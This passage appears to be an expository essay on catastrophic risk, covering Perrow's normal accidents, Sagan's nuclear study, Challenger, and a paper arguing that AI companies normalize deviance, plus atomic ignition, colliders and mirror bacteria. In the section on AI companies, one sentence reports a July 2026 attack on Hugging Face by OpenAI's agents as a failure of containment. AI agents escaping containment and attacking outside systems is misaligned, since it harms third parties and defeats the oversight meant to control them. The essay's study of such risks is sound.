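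A system can have either property without the other. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so people at least understand what is happening when it fails. A university is full of unexpected interactions but loosely coupled, so a colleague can replace an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so its operators may have to diagnose a failure they have never seen while it is still spreading.

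Combining tight coupling with complexity also makes it hard to decide who should be in charge. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because events move quickly and only people at the top can see the whole system. But complex systems also need local discretion, because only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. At Three Mile Island, the operators made things worse by following their training. Having every operator improvise would also be dangerous, since one person's action can within seconds disrupt what another is doing. Perrow saw no clear solution except redesign. He wanted society to abandon some systems, shrink others and make the rest simpler or more loosely coupled, as air traffic control became when new rules kept aircraft further apart.

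Perrow applied the theory narrowly. He wrote that most accidents begin with the failure of a single component and are preventable. He thought large, avoidable mistakes had caused both Chernobyl and the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, so he counted neither as a normal accident. He also noticed that many things have to go wrong before an accident becomes a catastrophe. The US government counted 17 toxic releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly as Bhopal, but each time the wind, the time of day or the distance from houses prevented a disaster. Chance would protect people much less in a nuclear war, because the weapons are aimed at their targets.

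Even Three Mile Island may not fit the theory. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and an operator realized what was happening after about 20 minutes, according to *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights. The operators in Pennsylvania never heard about it. Hopkins (2001) argues in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* that poor management, especially poor communication, explains the accident better than technology does. Davis-Besse shows that someone could understand the fault in time, although that reactor was running at low power, which made it more forgiving. The one report that mattered is also much easier to pick out after the accident than before it.

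### Organizations that rarely fail

Other researchers started from the opposite observation, that some dangerous organizations hardly ever have a serious accident. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied American aircraft carriers, whose crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck under severe time pressure. A carrier's formal structure is a steep hierarchy. Rochlin and colleagues had expected people to run it according to the rules, with constant formal orders, and were surprised by how flexibly the crew worked from day to day.

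High-reliability theory grew out of studies like this one. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists the traits that high-reliability organizations share. These organizations put safety first, build in backups, train continually, often by simulation, and encourage everyone to watch for signs of trouble. Their answer to Perrow's dilemma about control is to centralize goals and culture while leaving many decisions to the people on the spot. In a passage quoted in the blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019), Scott Sagan summarizes the theory as a belief that well-designed organizations "can compensate for well-known human frailties", so it does not assume that individuals are unusually careful.

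The evidence comes from a small number of favourable cases. *Chapter 1 for Organizing for Reliability* points out that the original studies looked at subunits, such as an aircraft carrier's flight operations, rather than whole organizations. It also suggests that even these units probably keep some procedures that have lost their purpose, as in the story of a gun drill that still included a man to hold the horses, a task nobody understood until a First World War veteran explained it. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, consider the findings of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. A carrier crew also performs its most dangerous task many times a day, and a pilot who misses a landing can usually go round again, while nuclear commanders can only rehearse theirs.

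### How Sagan tested the two theories

Sagan compared the theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using formerly classified records of the American nuclear command. The case should have favoured high-reliability theory. Everyone from the president down wanted to avoid an accidental nuclear explosion, money was plentiful, and the people who handled the weapons worked under military discipline. If that theory was right, the records should have shown few serious incidents and steady learning from them. Perrow's theory predicted dangerous surprises even under these conditions.

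| Question | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory | What Sagan found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do backups make the system safer? | Yes, they catch errors | Not always, because they add complexity | Backups often concealed faults that could disable several safeguards together |
| Does safety come first? | Yes, if leaders insist on it | Other goals compete with it | Safety often lost to group interests and pressure to keep operating |
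| Does training prevent accidents? | Yes | Not when failures combine in unexpected ways | Group interests made training ineffective |
| Does the organization learn? | Yes, from experience and simulation | Only to a limited extent | Often not, and some of its lessons made matters worse |

Sagan concluded that the record supported Perrow. In *Limits of safety*, a conference summary of his research, he warned that countries new to nuclear weapons would probably face even greater risks of accidents. Perrow credits him with improving the theory by showing how organizations' interests keep them from learning. An air force unit may lose money, prestige or its commander if it reports its mistakes, so it has a reason to describe them as minor.

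The test is less conclusive than it looks, because both sides can cite a near miss as evidence. Sagan can argue that the system keeps producing dangerous failures, while a high-reliability theorist can reply that the safeguards worked. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 support both views, since the system's own tests helped produce the false data and independent sensors quickly exposed it. Sagan also looked for dangerous episodes, so his book cannot establish how often they occurred. His evidence on learning is stronger, because an organization that conceals or misreads its near misses lacks the learning that high-reliability theorists consider necessary for safety.

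### When a safeguard causes the failure

The valve lamp at Three Mile Island may have done more harm than having no lamp, because operators without one would have had to check the valve another way. The Princeton University Press edition of *Normal Accidents* notes that tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown at Chernobyl. In one of Sagan's cases from the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing a fence. The sabotage alarm rang the wrong bell at a base in Wisconsin and sent pilots to their nuclear-armed fighters.

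Safeguards can backfire because they are parts too, and can break and affect other parts. They may also share a hidden weakness, such as a common power supply, that disables them all at once. *On the Brink*, The American Scholar's review of Eric Schlosser's book on nuclear weapon accidents, calls this "the problem of redundancy problem". People may also take more risks because they believe a backup will protect them.

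The effect can be large enough that an extra backup makes the system less safe. Suppose, using invented figures, that a safety device fails 1 percent of the time when it is needed, and that a tenth of those failures come from a weakness shared by every device of its type. Suppose also that each device has a 0.02 percent chance of causing an accident itself.

- With one device, the total risk is 1 + 0.02, or 1.02 percent.
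- With two, the chance that both fail is 0.1 percent from the shared weakness plus about 0.008 percent from separate faults. Adding 0.04 percent for accidents that the devices cause gives about 0.15 percent.
- With three, separate faults hardly matter, but the shared weakness still contributes 0.1 percent and the devices themselves 0.06 percent, which makes 0.16 percent.

The second device is well worth having, but the third makes the system slightly more dangerous. A third device of a different type that lacked the shared weakness could still help a great deal. Engineers therefore cannot assume that adding a safeguard always reduces the risk, though Perrow's theory is not a reason to reject safeguards in general.

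### The Challenger launch

Perrow did not count the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as a normal accident either, because he thought it was clearly avoidable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan tried to explain why competent people had failed to avoid it. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) introduced the term "normalization of deviance" for a gradual process in which people break their own safety standards, nothing bad happens, and they come to regard the breach as normal.

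*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Flexible O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers had found and openly recorded erosion of the rings on earlier flights, but NASA took each safe return as a sign that the damage was tolerable. On 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for the next morning, engineers at the rocket company Morton Thiokol argued that the seals might fail and that the launch should wait, but they were overruled. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

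NASA had once required engineers to show that a flight was safe. By then, after years of successful launches and with the schedule slipping, the people urging caution had to prove that a flight was unsafe. In Vaughan's account, the managers sincerely believed that the launch was safe and did not knowingly risk lives to save time. Their organization had given them years of reasons for that belief.

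The safe returns were weaker evidence than they seemed. The shuttle had flown 24 times before without losing a crew, but it had never launched in such cold. Even if every flight had carried a 4 percent risk of disaster, 24 straight successes would still have occurred about 38 percent of the time. At 95 percent confidence, that record rules out only risks above roughly 12 percent a flight.

### Are AI companies drifting in the same way?

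Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies show the same pattern. They base this on *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and identify four mechanisms.

Production pressure comes from competition between companies and between the United States and China, which makes any test that might delay a release look like an obstacle. False assurance arises when a company treats good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence that its next, more capable model will be safe. Structural secrecy means that the division of labour keeps safety information away from the people who make decisions, even if nobody deliberately conceals it. Barkett and colleagues cite the public resignations of safety researchers as a sign of it. The last mechanism is weak independent oversight, since companies write, carry out and enforce the safety policies meant to restrain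 them.

Boeing is an example of weak oversight. Its engineers gave flight-control software more and more authority over the aircraft while letting the software depend on a single sensor. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). When the FAA's own engineers raised concerns, their managers overruled them. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) likewise find in *Catastrophic Liability* that AI models are checked largely by the companies that build them or by evaluators working under contract.

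Of the four mechanisms, oversight has the strongest evidence, because outsiders can see who writes and carries out the tests. But "erosion", Barkett and colleagues' word for the problem, fits AI poorly, because the FAA had real authority and gave some of it away, whereas few governments have had comparable authority over AI companies. Resignations are weaker evidence of structural secrecy. If a researcher leaves because managers heard a warning and rejected it, the disagreement was serious, but the information did reach the top. Barkett and colleagues also cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which shows that containment can fail but not that normalization caused the failure.

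A bigger difficulty is that all three historical cases ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often those mechanisms lead to catastrophe. Perrow similarly objects that when accident investigators find conditions A and B at a wrecked plant, they blame A and B, and nobody checks how many other plants had both and ran safely.

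The size of this problem depends on how common the mechanisms are elsewhere. Suppose that 5 percent of organizations will suffer a disaster, that all of these show the four mechanisms, and that 80 percent of the others do too. Finding the mechanisms in one organization raises our estimate of its chance of disaster only from 5 percent to about 6 percent. If only 10 percent of the others showed them, the estimate would rise to about 34 percent. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and railways. They take this as support, but if the process is at work in every industry, we cannot use it by itself to predict which one is heading for disaster.

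Barkett and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The full evidence appears only after a disaster, and what they see in AI companies now could also reflect organizations learning under difficult conditions. Engineers can inspect an O-ring, but they often cannot tell whether an AI model's strange behaviour is normal or a warning. AI researchers also discuss these dangers far more than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, and a government's AI programme may not behave like a company.

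One proposed way to tell drift from learning is to track how companies revise their safety policies over the years. Revisions that respond to new safety findings would suggest learning, while revisions that loosen the policies after a competitor's release would suggest drift. Nobody has done this study yet, and its results may be hard to interpret because a new model often brings new safety findings and new competition at the same time.

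One of their recommendations makes sense in either case. A company would release a model in stages, moving to the next only with positive evidence that it was safe, and someone who did not answer to the people trying to ship the product could stop the release. Under such a rule, the engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch would not have had to prove that the seals would fail.

### Can anyone refute a claim that accidents are inevitable?

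Perrow's prediction of normal accidents has no date, so no period of safe operation can refute it. If a plant runs for fifty years without a normal accident, a supporter of Perrow can say that the accident has not happened yet. High-reliability theorists can similarly explain away an accident at an organization they admired by saying that it had stopped behaving like a high-reliability organization.

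Perrow's theory is easier to defend if "inevitable" means that some risk remains however hard people try, and that only redesign can remove it. This version predicts that complex, tightly coupled systems will have more accidents from unforeseen interactions than simple or loosely coupled ones, and that loosening the coupling will reduce them. It would be wrong if training alone made nuclear plants as free of such accidents as assembly lines. To test it fairly, researchers would have to rate each system's complexity before any accident, because hidden connections are much easier to see afterwards.

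The rate of accidents matters more in practice than whether one must happen eventually. Williams and Yampolskiy report an argument by Shrivastava and colleagues that inevitability makes no practical difference if the expected wait for an accident is much longer than the system's life. A plant that averages one such accident every 10,000 years and operates for 40 years has about a 0.4 percent chance of having one. A nuclear arsenal has no planned closing date, so the cumulative chance of an accident keeps rising even if the yearly rate is low.

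Shrivastava and colleagues also think that the two theories may describe different periods in the life of the same organization. The organization starts with sound procedures, but people gradually depart from them because their shortcuts work. This does little harm until an emergency requires everyone to coordinate closely again. Scott Snook developed this idea of drift in his study of two American fighters that shot down two helicopters carrying peacekeeping officials over northern Iraq. The weather was clear, the helicopters were on an announced flight plan, and the fighters had flown past to look at them before firing. Many small errors and mismatches between units combined to cause the shooting, after more than 1,000 flights without such a mistake. If Snook is right, an organization can slowly become less safe during a long period without accidents.

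### Could safety work make the eventual failure worse?

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, take the idea of inevitable failure to a startling conclusion. Imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first, so it would be kinder to refuse. They apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises:

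1. A safety failure will certainly occur. They suggest defining a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety work increases the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we should not do the safety work. The argument appears sound, but most people will reject its conclusion. Cappelen and colleagues present it as a puzzle and challenge readers to say which premise is false.

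They defend the first premise with three claims. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices. Preventing harm requires near-perfect precision, while causing it does not. And even if safety and danger grow at the same pace, danger will sometimes get ahead by chance. These are good reasons to expect some risk to remain, but they don't show that failure is certain. If the yearly risk falls fast enough, it may never add up to a likely failure, and the same objection applies to the claim in *Fail-Safe* that accidental war must come.

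To test the second premise, suppose a failure today would kill 10,000 people and the toll doubles every year. Suppose also that without safety work the first failure comes in year 3 and kills 80,000, while with it the first failure comes in year 10 and kills about 10 million. Safety work would then need more than a 99 percent chance of preventing failure altogether to be worthwhile, so on these assumptions the argument is very strong.

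But the calculation assumes that the first failure ends the danger. If companies instead carry on after the disaster in year 3, and the disaster in year 10 happens anyway, safety work saves 80,000 lives and causes no additional deaths. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a version of this objection in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, a town and a city. They agree that we should save the village, even though the first successful attack will then be larger. They reply that with AI nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen regardless, and that losing the village might prompt the town to protect itself.

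So the argument depends heavily on whether people would learn from an early failure. Three Mile Island was about as good as an early warning can be, because it had no detectable effect on anyone's health and led the NRC to change operator training, plant design and inspections. But an incident at Davis-Besse 18 months earlier had done less damage and could have served as a warning, and word of it did not reach the people who needed it. A disaster that killed 10,000 people would be much harder to ignore, but the deaths would be terrible and the lesson still might not last.

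The third premise is true of only some safety work. Methods that make a model reliable enough to sell may work like the chalk, because they bring in the money and confidence to build a stronger one. A rule that stops development until a company has shown its current model to be safe instead delays the stronger one. Other measures limit the damage, and Cappelen and colleagues accept that handles fixed to the rock, which a falling climber could grab, could be a good idea. They also exempt sterile surgical instruments and aircraft checklists, which do not obviously make the underlying technology more dangerous.

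They mention a ban on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument. Either would limit the scale of a potential disaster without a smaller one having to happen first. If governments would impose such limits after 10,000 deaths, they would do better to impose them before. If they would not, leaving out the safety work would gain nothing.

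## Experiments that might have destroyed the world

Perrow and Sagan studied accidents and near misses after they had happened. A few scientific experiments have raised the possibility of an accident that nobody would survive to study, so scientists had to judge the danger by argument before running them. The atomic bomb is the best-known case, and the physicists who built it assessed the risk more carefully than popular accounts suggest.

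### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how a fission bomb might work. Edward Teller, who was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, asked what the explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the bomb started this reaction, and the reaction heated the surrounding air enough to continue, it might spread through the whole atmosphere.

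Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, did a quick calculation and found this extremely unlikely. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the Los Alamos laboratory, was worried enough to take a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton. They concluded that they needed experiments to be sure, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Germany's leaders heard of a similar worry. In a memoir quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the armaments minister Albert Speer writes that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought that the earth under his rule might become a glowing star.

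The fullest early calculation is in LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, a year after the first test. It compares how fast fusion heats the air with how fast radiation cools it. The reaction can spread only if the heating is faster.

To calculate the heating, they used the fusion reaction that seemed most dangerous, in which two nitrogen nuclei turn into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus. It releases up to 17.7 million electronvolts, millions of times more than a molecule releases in an ordinary fire. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately overestimated the danger by assuming that any two nuclei that touched with enough energy would fuse, and that every fusion would release the full 17.7 million electronvolts.

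The cooling comes from electrons. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons around them, which give off X-rays when they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy out of the burning region.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the "safety factor". Any value above 1 means the reaction dies out. The factor is in the thousands at lower temperatures but falls as the air gets hotter. In a comment reproduced in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023), the historian Alex Wellerstein puts its lowest value at about 1.6 and says they found this uncomfortably low given the uncertainties.

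That low point requires a temperature of many tens of billions of degrees, but according to Wiescher and Langanke, a nuclear explosion heats the atmosphere to only a few million. The hot region would also have to be large, because the helium nuclei from the reaction travel about 57 metres through air before they stop and would carry much of their energy out of a smaller fireball. To heat a sphere of that radius to the dangerous temperature, more than a thousand tonnes of nuclear material would have to fission completely and put all of its energy into the air. The first bomb fissioned roughly a kilogram. In a fireball that large, the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with the surrounding radiation, which would cool the air further.

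The margin of 1.6 is less alarming than it sounds because it applied only in conditions that no bomb could create. The report still called further work highly desirable because the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis.

In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked another group to redo the calculation from first principles, and it reached essentially the same conclusion. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. For security reasons, nobody directly told Alexander Zucker and his fellow experimenters why the measurements were needed. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed. In the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory found that igniting the oceans would take twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain. It would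 also take a bomb of tens of millions of megatons, while the largest ever exploded released about 50 megatons.

Inside Science notes that this largest bomb also did not ignite the atmosphere. The Oak Ridge measurements are better evidence of safety, because they could have revealed a danger without killing everyone. If a test had ignited the atmosphere, no one would have survived to learn from it, so we can learn from a successful test only that it did not kill us.

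### Where "three in a million" comes from

People often say that the physicists went ahead after calculating a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the Earth. The figure comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl S. Buck. She based it on a conversation with Compton, and it appeared fourteen years after the first test. In the passage that Inside Science quotes, Compton says he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Buck then adds that "calculation proved the figures slightly less".

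Three in a million was therefore the highest risk of ignition Compton would accept. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* also describes the figure as a limit. In 1975, the radiation physicist Horace Dudley presented it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as the calculated risk. Bethe replied that there had never been such a probability and that ignition was impossible.

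The number later changed as well. Horgan gives it as "one in three million", which is a ninth of three in one million. The altered version also appears in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. That article covers a proposal by the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students that, before releasing an advanced AI, developers should calculate the chance that it will escape human control.

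It is hard to see what calculation Buck could have meant. LA-602 compares rates of energy gain and loss and gives no probability of disaster. Bethe told Horgan in 1991 that Compton had seen neither Bethe's calculations nor Konopinski's better ones, and that the question still haunted Compton when he spoke to Buck. The figure is useful as a recollection of how much risk one senior official thought he could accept, but not as an estimate of the danger.

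Bethe may have oversimplified the matter. He called Teller's idea "absolute nonsense" and said that he had felt completely certain at the test. Wellerstein suspects that by then Bethe was tired of the subject and played down how seriously people had taken it in 1945. Wiescher and Langanke add that the physicists could not call ignition impossible at the time because the fusion reactions had not been measured. The physicists' argument was strong, but it included an unmeasured quantity, for which they assumed the worst case.

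### Castle Bravo: the reaction nobody counted

Eight years after LA-602, weapon designers at the same laboratory made a serious mistake about an unmeasured quantity. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected it to release about 6 megatons, but it released about 15.

The fuel was a compound of deuterium and lithium. Lithium comes in two forms, and the designers were counting on the lighter one, lithium-6. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it splits into helium and tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen, which then fuses with the deuterium. The heavier form, lithium-7, made up about 60 percent of the lithium in the bomb, and the designers assumed it would add nothing useful to the explosion in the fraction of a second that mattered.

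This is roughly true of slow neutrons. But a fast enough neutron breaks lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron, and a hydrogen bomb produces enormous numbers of fast neutrons. The extra tritium fuelled more fusion, and the extra neutrons caused more fission in the bomb's uranium casing.

Radioactive fallout landed on inhabited islands, and the Americans did not evacuate the people of Rongelap until about two days later. The fallout also covered a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which was outside the announced danger zone. All 23 crew members became ill, and the radio operator died that September.

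The Bravo designers were among the best in the world and their theory of fusion was sound, but they had left one reaction out of the model, and rechecking the arithmetic would not have revealed the omission. In the ignition report, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not know how readily nitrogen fused, so they assumed the highest plausible value. The Bravo designers in effect assumed the lowest for lithium-7, whose behavior under these conditions they did not know. That is a natural choice for predicting a yield, but a bad one for deciding how far away people need to be.

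A safety case with several large, separate margins can hold despite one bad mistake. An error as large as Bravo's, a factor of 2.5, would have exceeded the safety factor of 1.6 at its lowest point. The atmosphere still would not have ignited, because the temperature and the size of the fireball fell short of what ignition required by far more than 2.5 times.

### Particle colliders and the evidence of cosmic rays

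Particle colliders smash atomic nuclei or their parts together at almost the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York in 2000, and again before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that a collision might destroy the Earth. They had three main scenarios:

- The collision makes a tiny black hole, which sinks into the Earth and slowly swallows it.
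- It makes a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself.
- It tips empty space into a more stable state, and the change spreads outwards at the speed of light.

A strangelet would spread much like gray goo, but through a physical process rather than engineered machines. Physicists could not calculate how this process would behave the way they had for nitrogen, because nobody knew whether strangelets could exist. Instead, they looked for places in nature where the experiment's conditions had already occurred.

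Cosmic rays, mostly atomic nuclei from space, hit the Earth all the time, some with far more energy than any collider can provide. When a cosmic-ray proton with an energy of about 100,000 trillion electronvolts hits a stationary proton, the collision is equivalent to two protons meeting head-on at the LHC's full design energy. According to CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, cosmic rays have already caused about 100,000 times as many such collisions on Earth as the LHC's whole programme would. The argument is that if these collisions could destroy a planet, they would already have destroyed the Earth.

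The cosmic-ray argument has a weakness, because whatever a cosmic ray makes keeps moving at nearly the speed of light and might pass through the Earth without harm. In a collider, the two beams cancel each other's motion, so a dangerous object might be almost at rest and stay on Earth. An electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth whether a cosmic ray or a collider made it, but a neutral one made by a cosmic ray might not.

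Physicists repaired the argument by looking at denser objects. Cosmic rays also hit white dwarfs and neutron stars, the compressed remains of dead stars, which are dense enough to trap the black holes that would cause most concern. Astronomers can see very old white dwarfs and neutron stars that have survived. For strangelets, physicists pointed to the survival of the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield its surface from heavy nuclei. This evidence is stronger than the survival of the Earth, because humans could only find themselves on an Earth that had survived.

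Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, pointed out that people can only observe a planet that has survived. If catastrophes sterilized most regions of the universe every thousand years, a few planets would still survive by luck long enough to produce intelligent life, and their inhabitants would all find an unbroken record of survival. Our own long record therefore cannot rule out even a very high rate of disaster. The record of nuclear near misses has the same problem.

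Tegmark and Bostrom tried to correct for this with the date of the Earth's formation. The Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, and many other planets are older. If disasters struck each region of space once every billion years on average and left it uninhabitable, a planet that formed 3 billion years after another would have only about 5 percent of the earlier planet's chance of producing observers, because its region would have to stay safe for 3 billion years longer. Most observers would then live on early planets. We live on a rather late one, which suggests that such disasters are rare. They concluded that these disasters happen less often than about once every billion years.

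An earlier study by the physicist Robert Jaffe and colleagues found that the risk from accelerators is less than a thousandth of the natural risk. Multiplying that by the upper bound on the natural risk, one in a billion per year, gives a bound of one in a trillion per year for accelerators, which Tegmark and Bostrom considered "reassuringly small".

*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that the date of formation can show that disasters are rare only for certain kinds of disaster. The calculation works if a disaster ruins a region for planets that have not formed yet, as a change in empty space would. But a strangelet can destroy only a planet that already exists, so the danger begins when the planet forms. Early and late planets then have to survive for the same time, about 4.6 billion years in our case. At one disaster per billion years, each would have about a 1 percent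 chance of surviving that long, so we could not infer the rate from living on a late one.

The objection seems right, and it leaves the trillion-to-one figure unsupported for most planet-sized disasters, but it doesn't suggest that colliders are dangerous. We could still exist if a distant white dwarf had collapsed, so finding so many intact is evidence about the risk from black holes that is mostly free of the selection effect. These stars are better evidence of safety than our own survival or the age of our planet.

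### What if the safety argument is wrong?

Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist who helped develop the argument from dense stars, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which reports his remark, argues that such a number is not robust because the chance that the estimate is wrong is far larger than the estimate itself.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this objection into a formula and used the LHC as their test case. An expert who calculates the chance of a disaster is really giving its chance if the argument is sound. The argument may rest on a false theory, a model that leaves something out, or a slip in the calculation. Castle Bravo is an example of the second. If X is the disaster and A means that the safety argument is sound, the full probability is:

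P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The first term covers the case where the argument holds, and the second the case where it fails. The vertical bar means "given that".

Suppose physicists claim a risk of one in a trillion. Suppose also that one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that the risk would be one in a million if this one did. Then:

- The sound case contributes 0.999 × 10⁻¹², or about one in a trillion.
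- The flawed case contributes 0.001 × 10⁻⁶, or one in a billion.

The possibility of a flaw in the argument adds a thousand times as much risk as the physicists calculated. With 8 billion people on Earth, the expected number of deaths rises from 0.008 to about 8. Replacing one in a trillion with Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ would barely lower this number, because the risk from a flaw would stay the same.

A better way to lower the total is to find another argument that would not fail for the same reason. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total falls to about two in a trillion. Independence is hard to achieve, as it is with backup devices in a power plant. The arguments from the Moon and from white dwarfs concern different objects, but both depend on the same understanding of cosmic rays.

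The formula is useful for identifying which numbers not to trust, but much less useful for replacing them, because somebody has to estimate the risk if the argument fails. The one-in-a-million figure for that risk was an assumption. If the right figure were one in a billion, the total risk would be only two in a trillion. If it were one in a hundred, the total would be one in 100,000, and no sensible government would allow the experiment. Retractions of scientific papers give a rough lower limit for how often published arguments are flawed, but we have no comparable evidence for how often the danger is real when an argument about the end of the world is flawed.

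A critic could use this gap to block almost anything, because any safety argument might be wrong and anyone can imagine a disaster that would follow if it were. But a flaw in a proof of safety doesn't make the danger likely. If someone found a mistake in the analysis of white dwarfs, it would still be true that nobody has ever seen a strangelet or a microscopic black hole. Anyone using the formula has to include that background knowledge too, and people who know the physics will usually put the remaining risk very low.

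In his dispute with Dudley, Bethe said that ignition was not a matter of probability, and given the laws of nuclear physics he was right. But someone deciding whether to explode the first bomb also had to ask how likely it was that the physicists had misunderstood or misapplied those laws. That doubt seems to have been small in 1945, because ignition had to overcome several unrelated obstacles. By the 1970s, several groups had redone the calculation and others had measured the reactions, so very little of it remained.

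### Mirror bacteria: stopping in advance

In the cases so far, scientists looked for an argument that it was safe to continue. A group of biologists also looked for one but decided they did not have it.

Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things on Earth build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which are attractive as drugs because the body's enzymes do not easily break them down. A mirror bacterium would be a whole cell built from such molecules. Nobody has made one, but several researchers had hoped to.

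In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should build a mirror cell. They included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who had worked towards one before giving up that goal. They feared that the reversed structure that makes mirror drugs last would also protect a mirror germ. Immune systems recognize many invaders by the shape of their molecules and might fail to respond properly to reversed ones. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. An escaped strain might spread through soil and water and infect people, animals and plants, with no natural enemy to limit its numbers.

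The strongest reason for doubt is that a mirror bacterium could not use most of the sugars and proteins around it, because they would have the wrong shape. But some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and ordinary bacteria can grow on them. Engineers could also give a mirror cell the ability to use common sugars, or build one that lives on sunlight and carbon dioxide. The warning's technical report treated lack of food as a limit on growth that nobody should rely on.

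Mirror bacteria are a more serious worry than gray goo because they would need only the abilities that ordinary bacteria already have, carried out with mirror-image molecules. Drexler's free-living replicator would have had to combine several abilities that no machine has. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" still estimated that building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would take large investments.

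They recommended that nobody fund or carry out work aimed at making mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe. Scientists and policy specialists discussed this at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, but neither recommendation is binding on laboratories.

Much of the argument since has been about how far the research should go. Hardly anyone wants to give up mirror-image drugs. Mirror ribosomes are harder to judge. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, and a mirror version would make such drugs much easier to produce, but it would also be one of the main steps towards a living mirror cell. Some chemists fear that a broad ban would end useful work to prevent something that may never be possible. Others answer that once a mirror cell is easy to make, it will be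 too late to ask everyone not to make one.

The warning could also be mistaken. Immune systems might cope better than the authors expect, or mirror cells might always lose the competition for food. But heeding a mistaken warning would deprive the world only of a scientific curiosity and perhaps a convenient way to make some medicines, whereas if a correct warning is ignored, there may be no way to remove the organism once it has spread. Restraint was also unusually easy for the authors, because no company was selling mirror bacteria, no army was asking for them, and chemistry could supply most of the benefits without a living cell.

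### When is a small chance of ruin worth taking?

Stopping is harder when the technology offers something people badly need. In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) describes a choice between using a technology and risking a failure that civilization may not survive, or refusing it and suffering through life without it. His historical precedents are the first nuclear test and the sending of radio messages to extraterrestrials, who might be helpful or deadly. His current examples are artificial general intelligence and stratospheric geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflecting particles high in the atmosphere.

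Baum thinks the answer varies from case to case, depending on how likely and how severe a failure would be and on how bad life would be without the technology.

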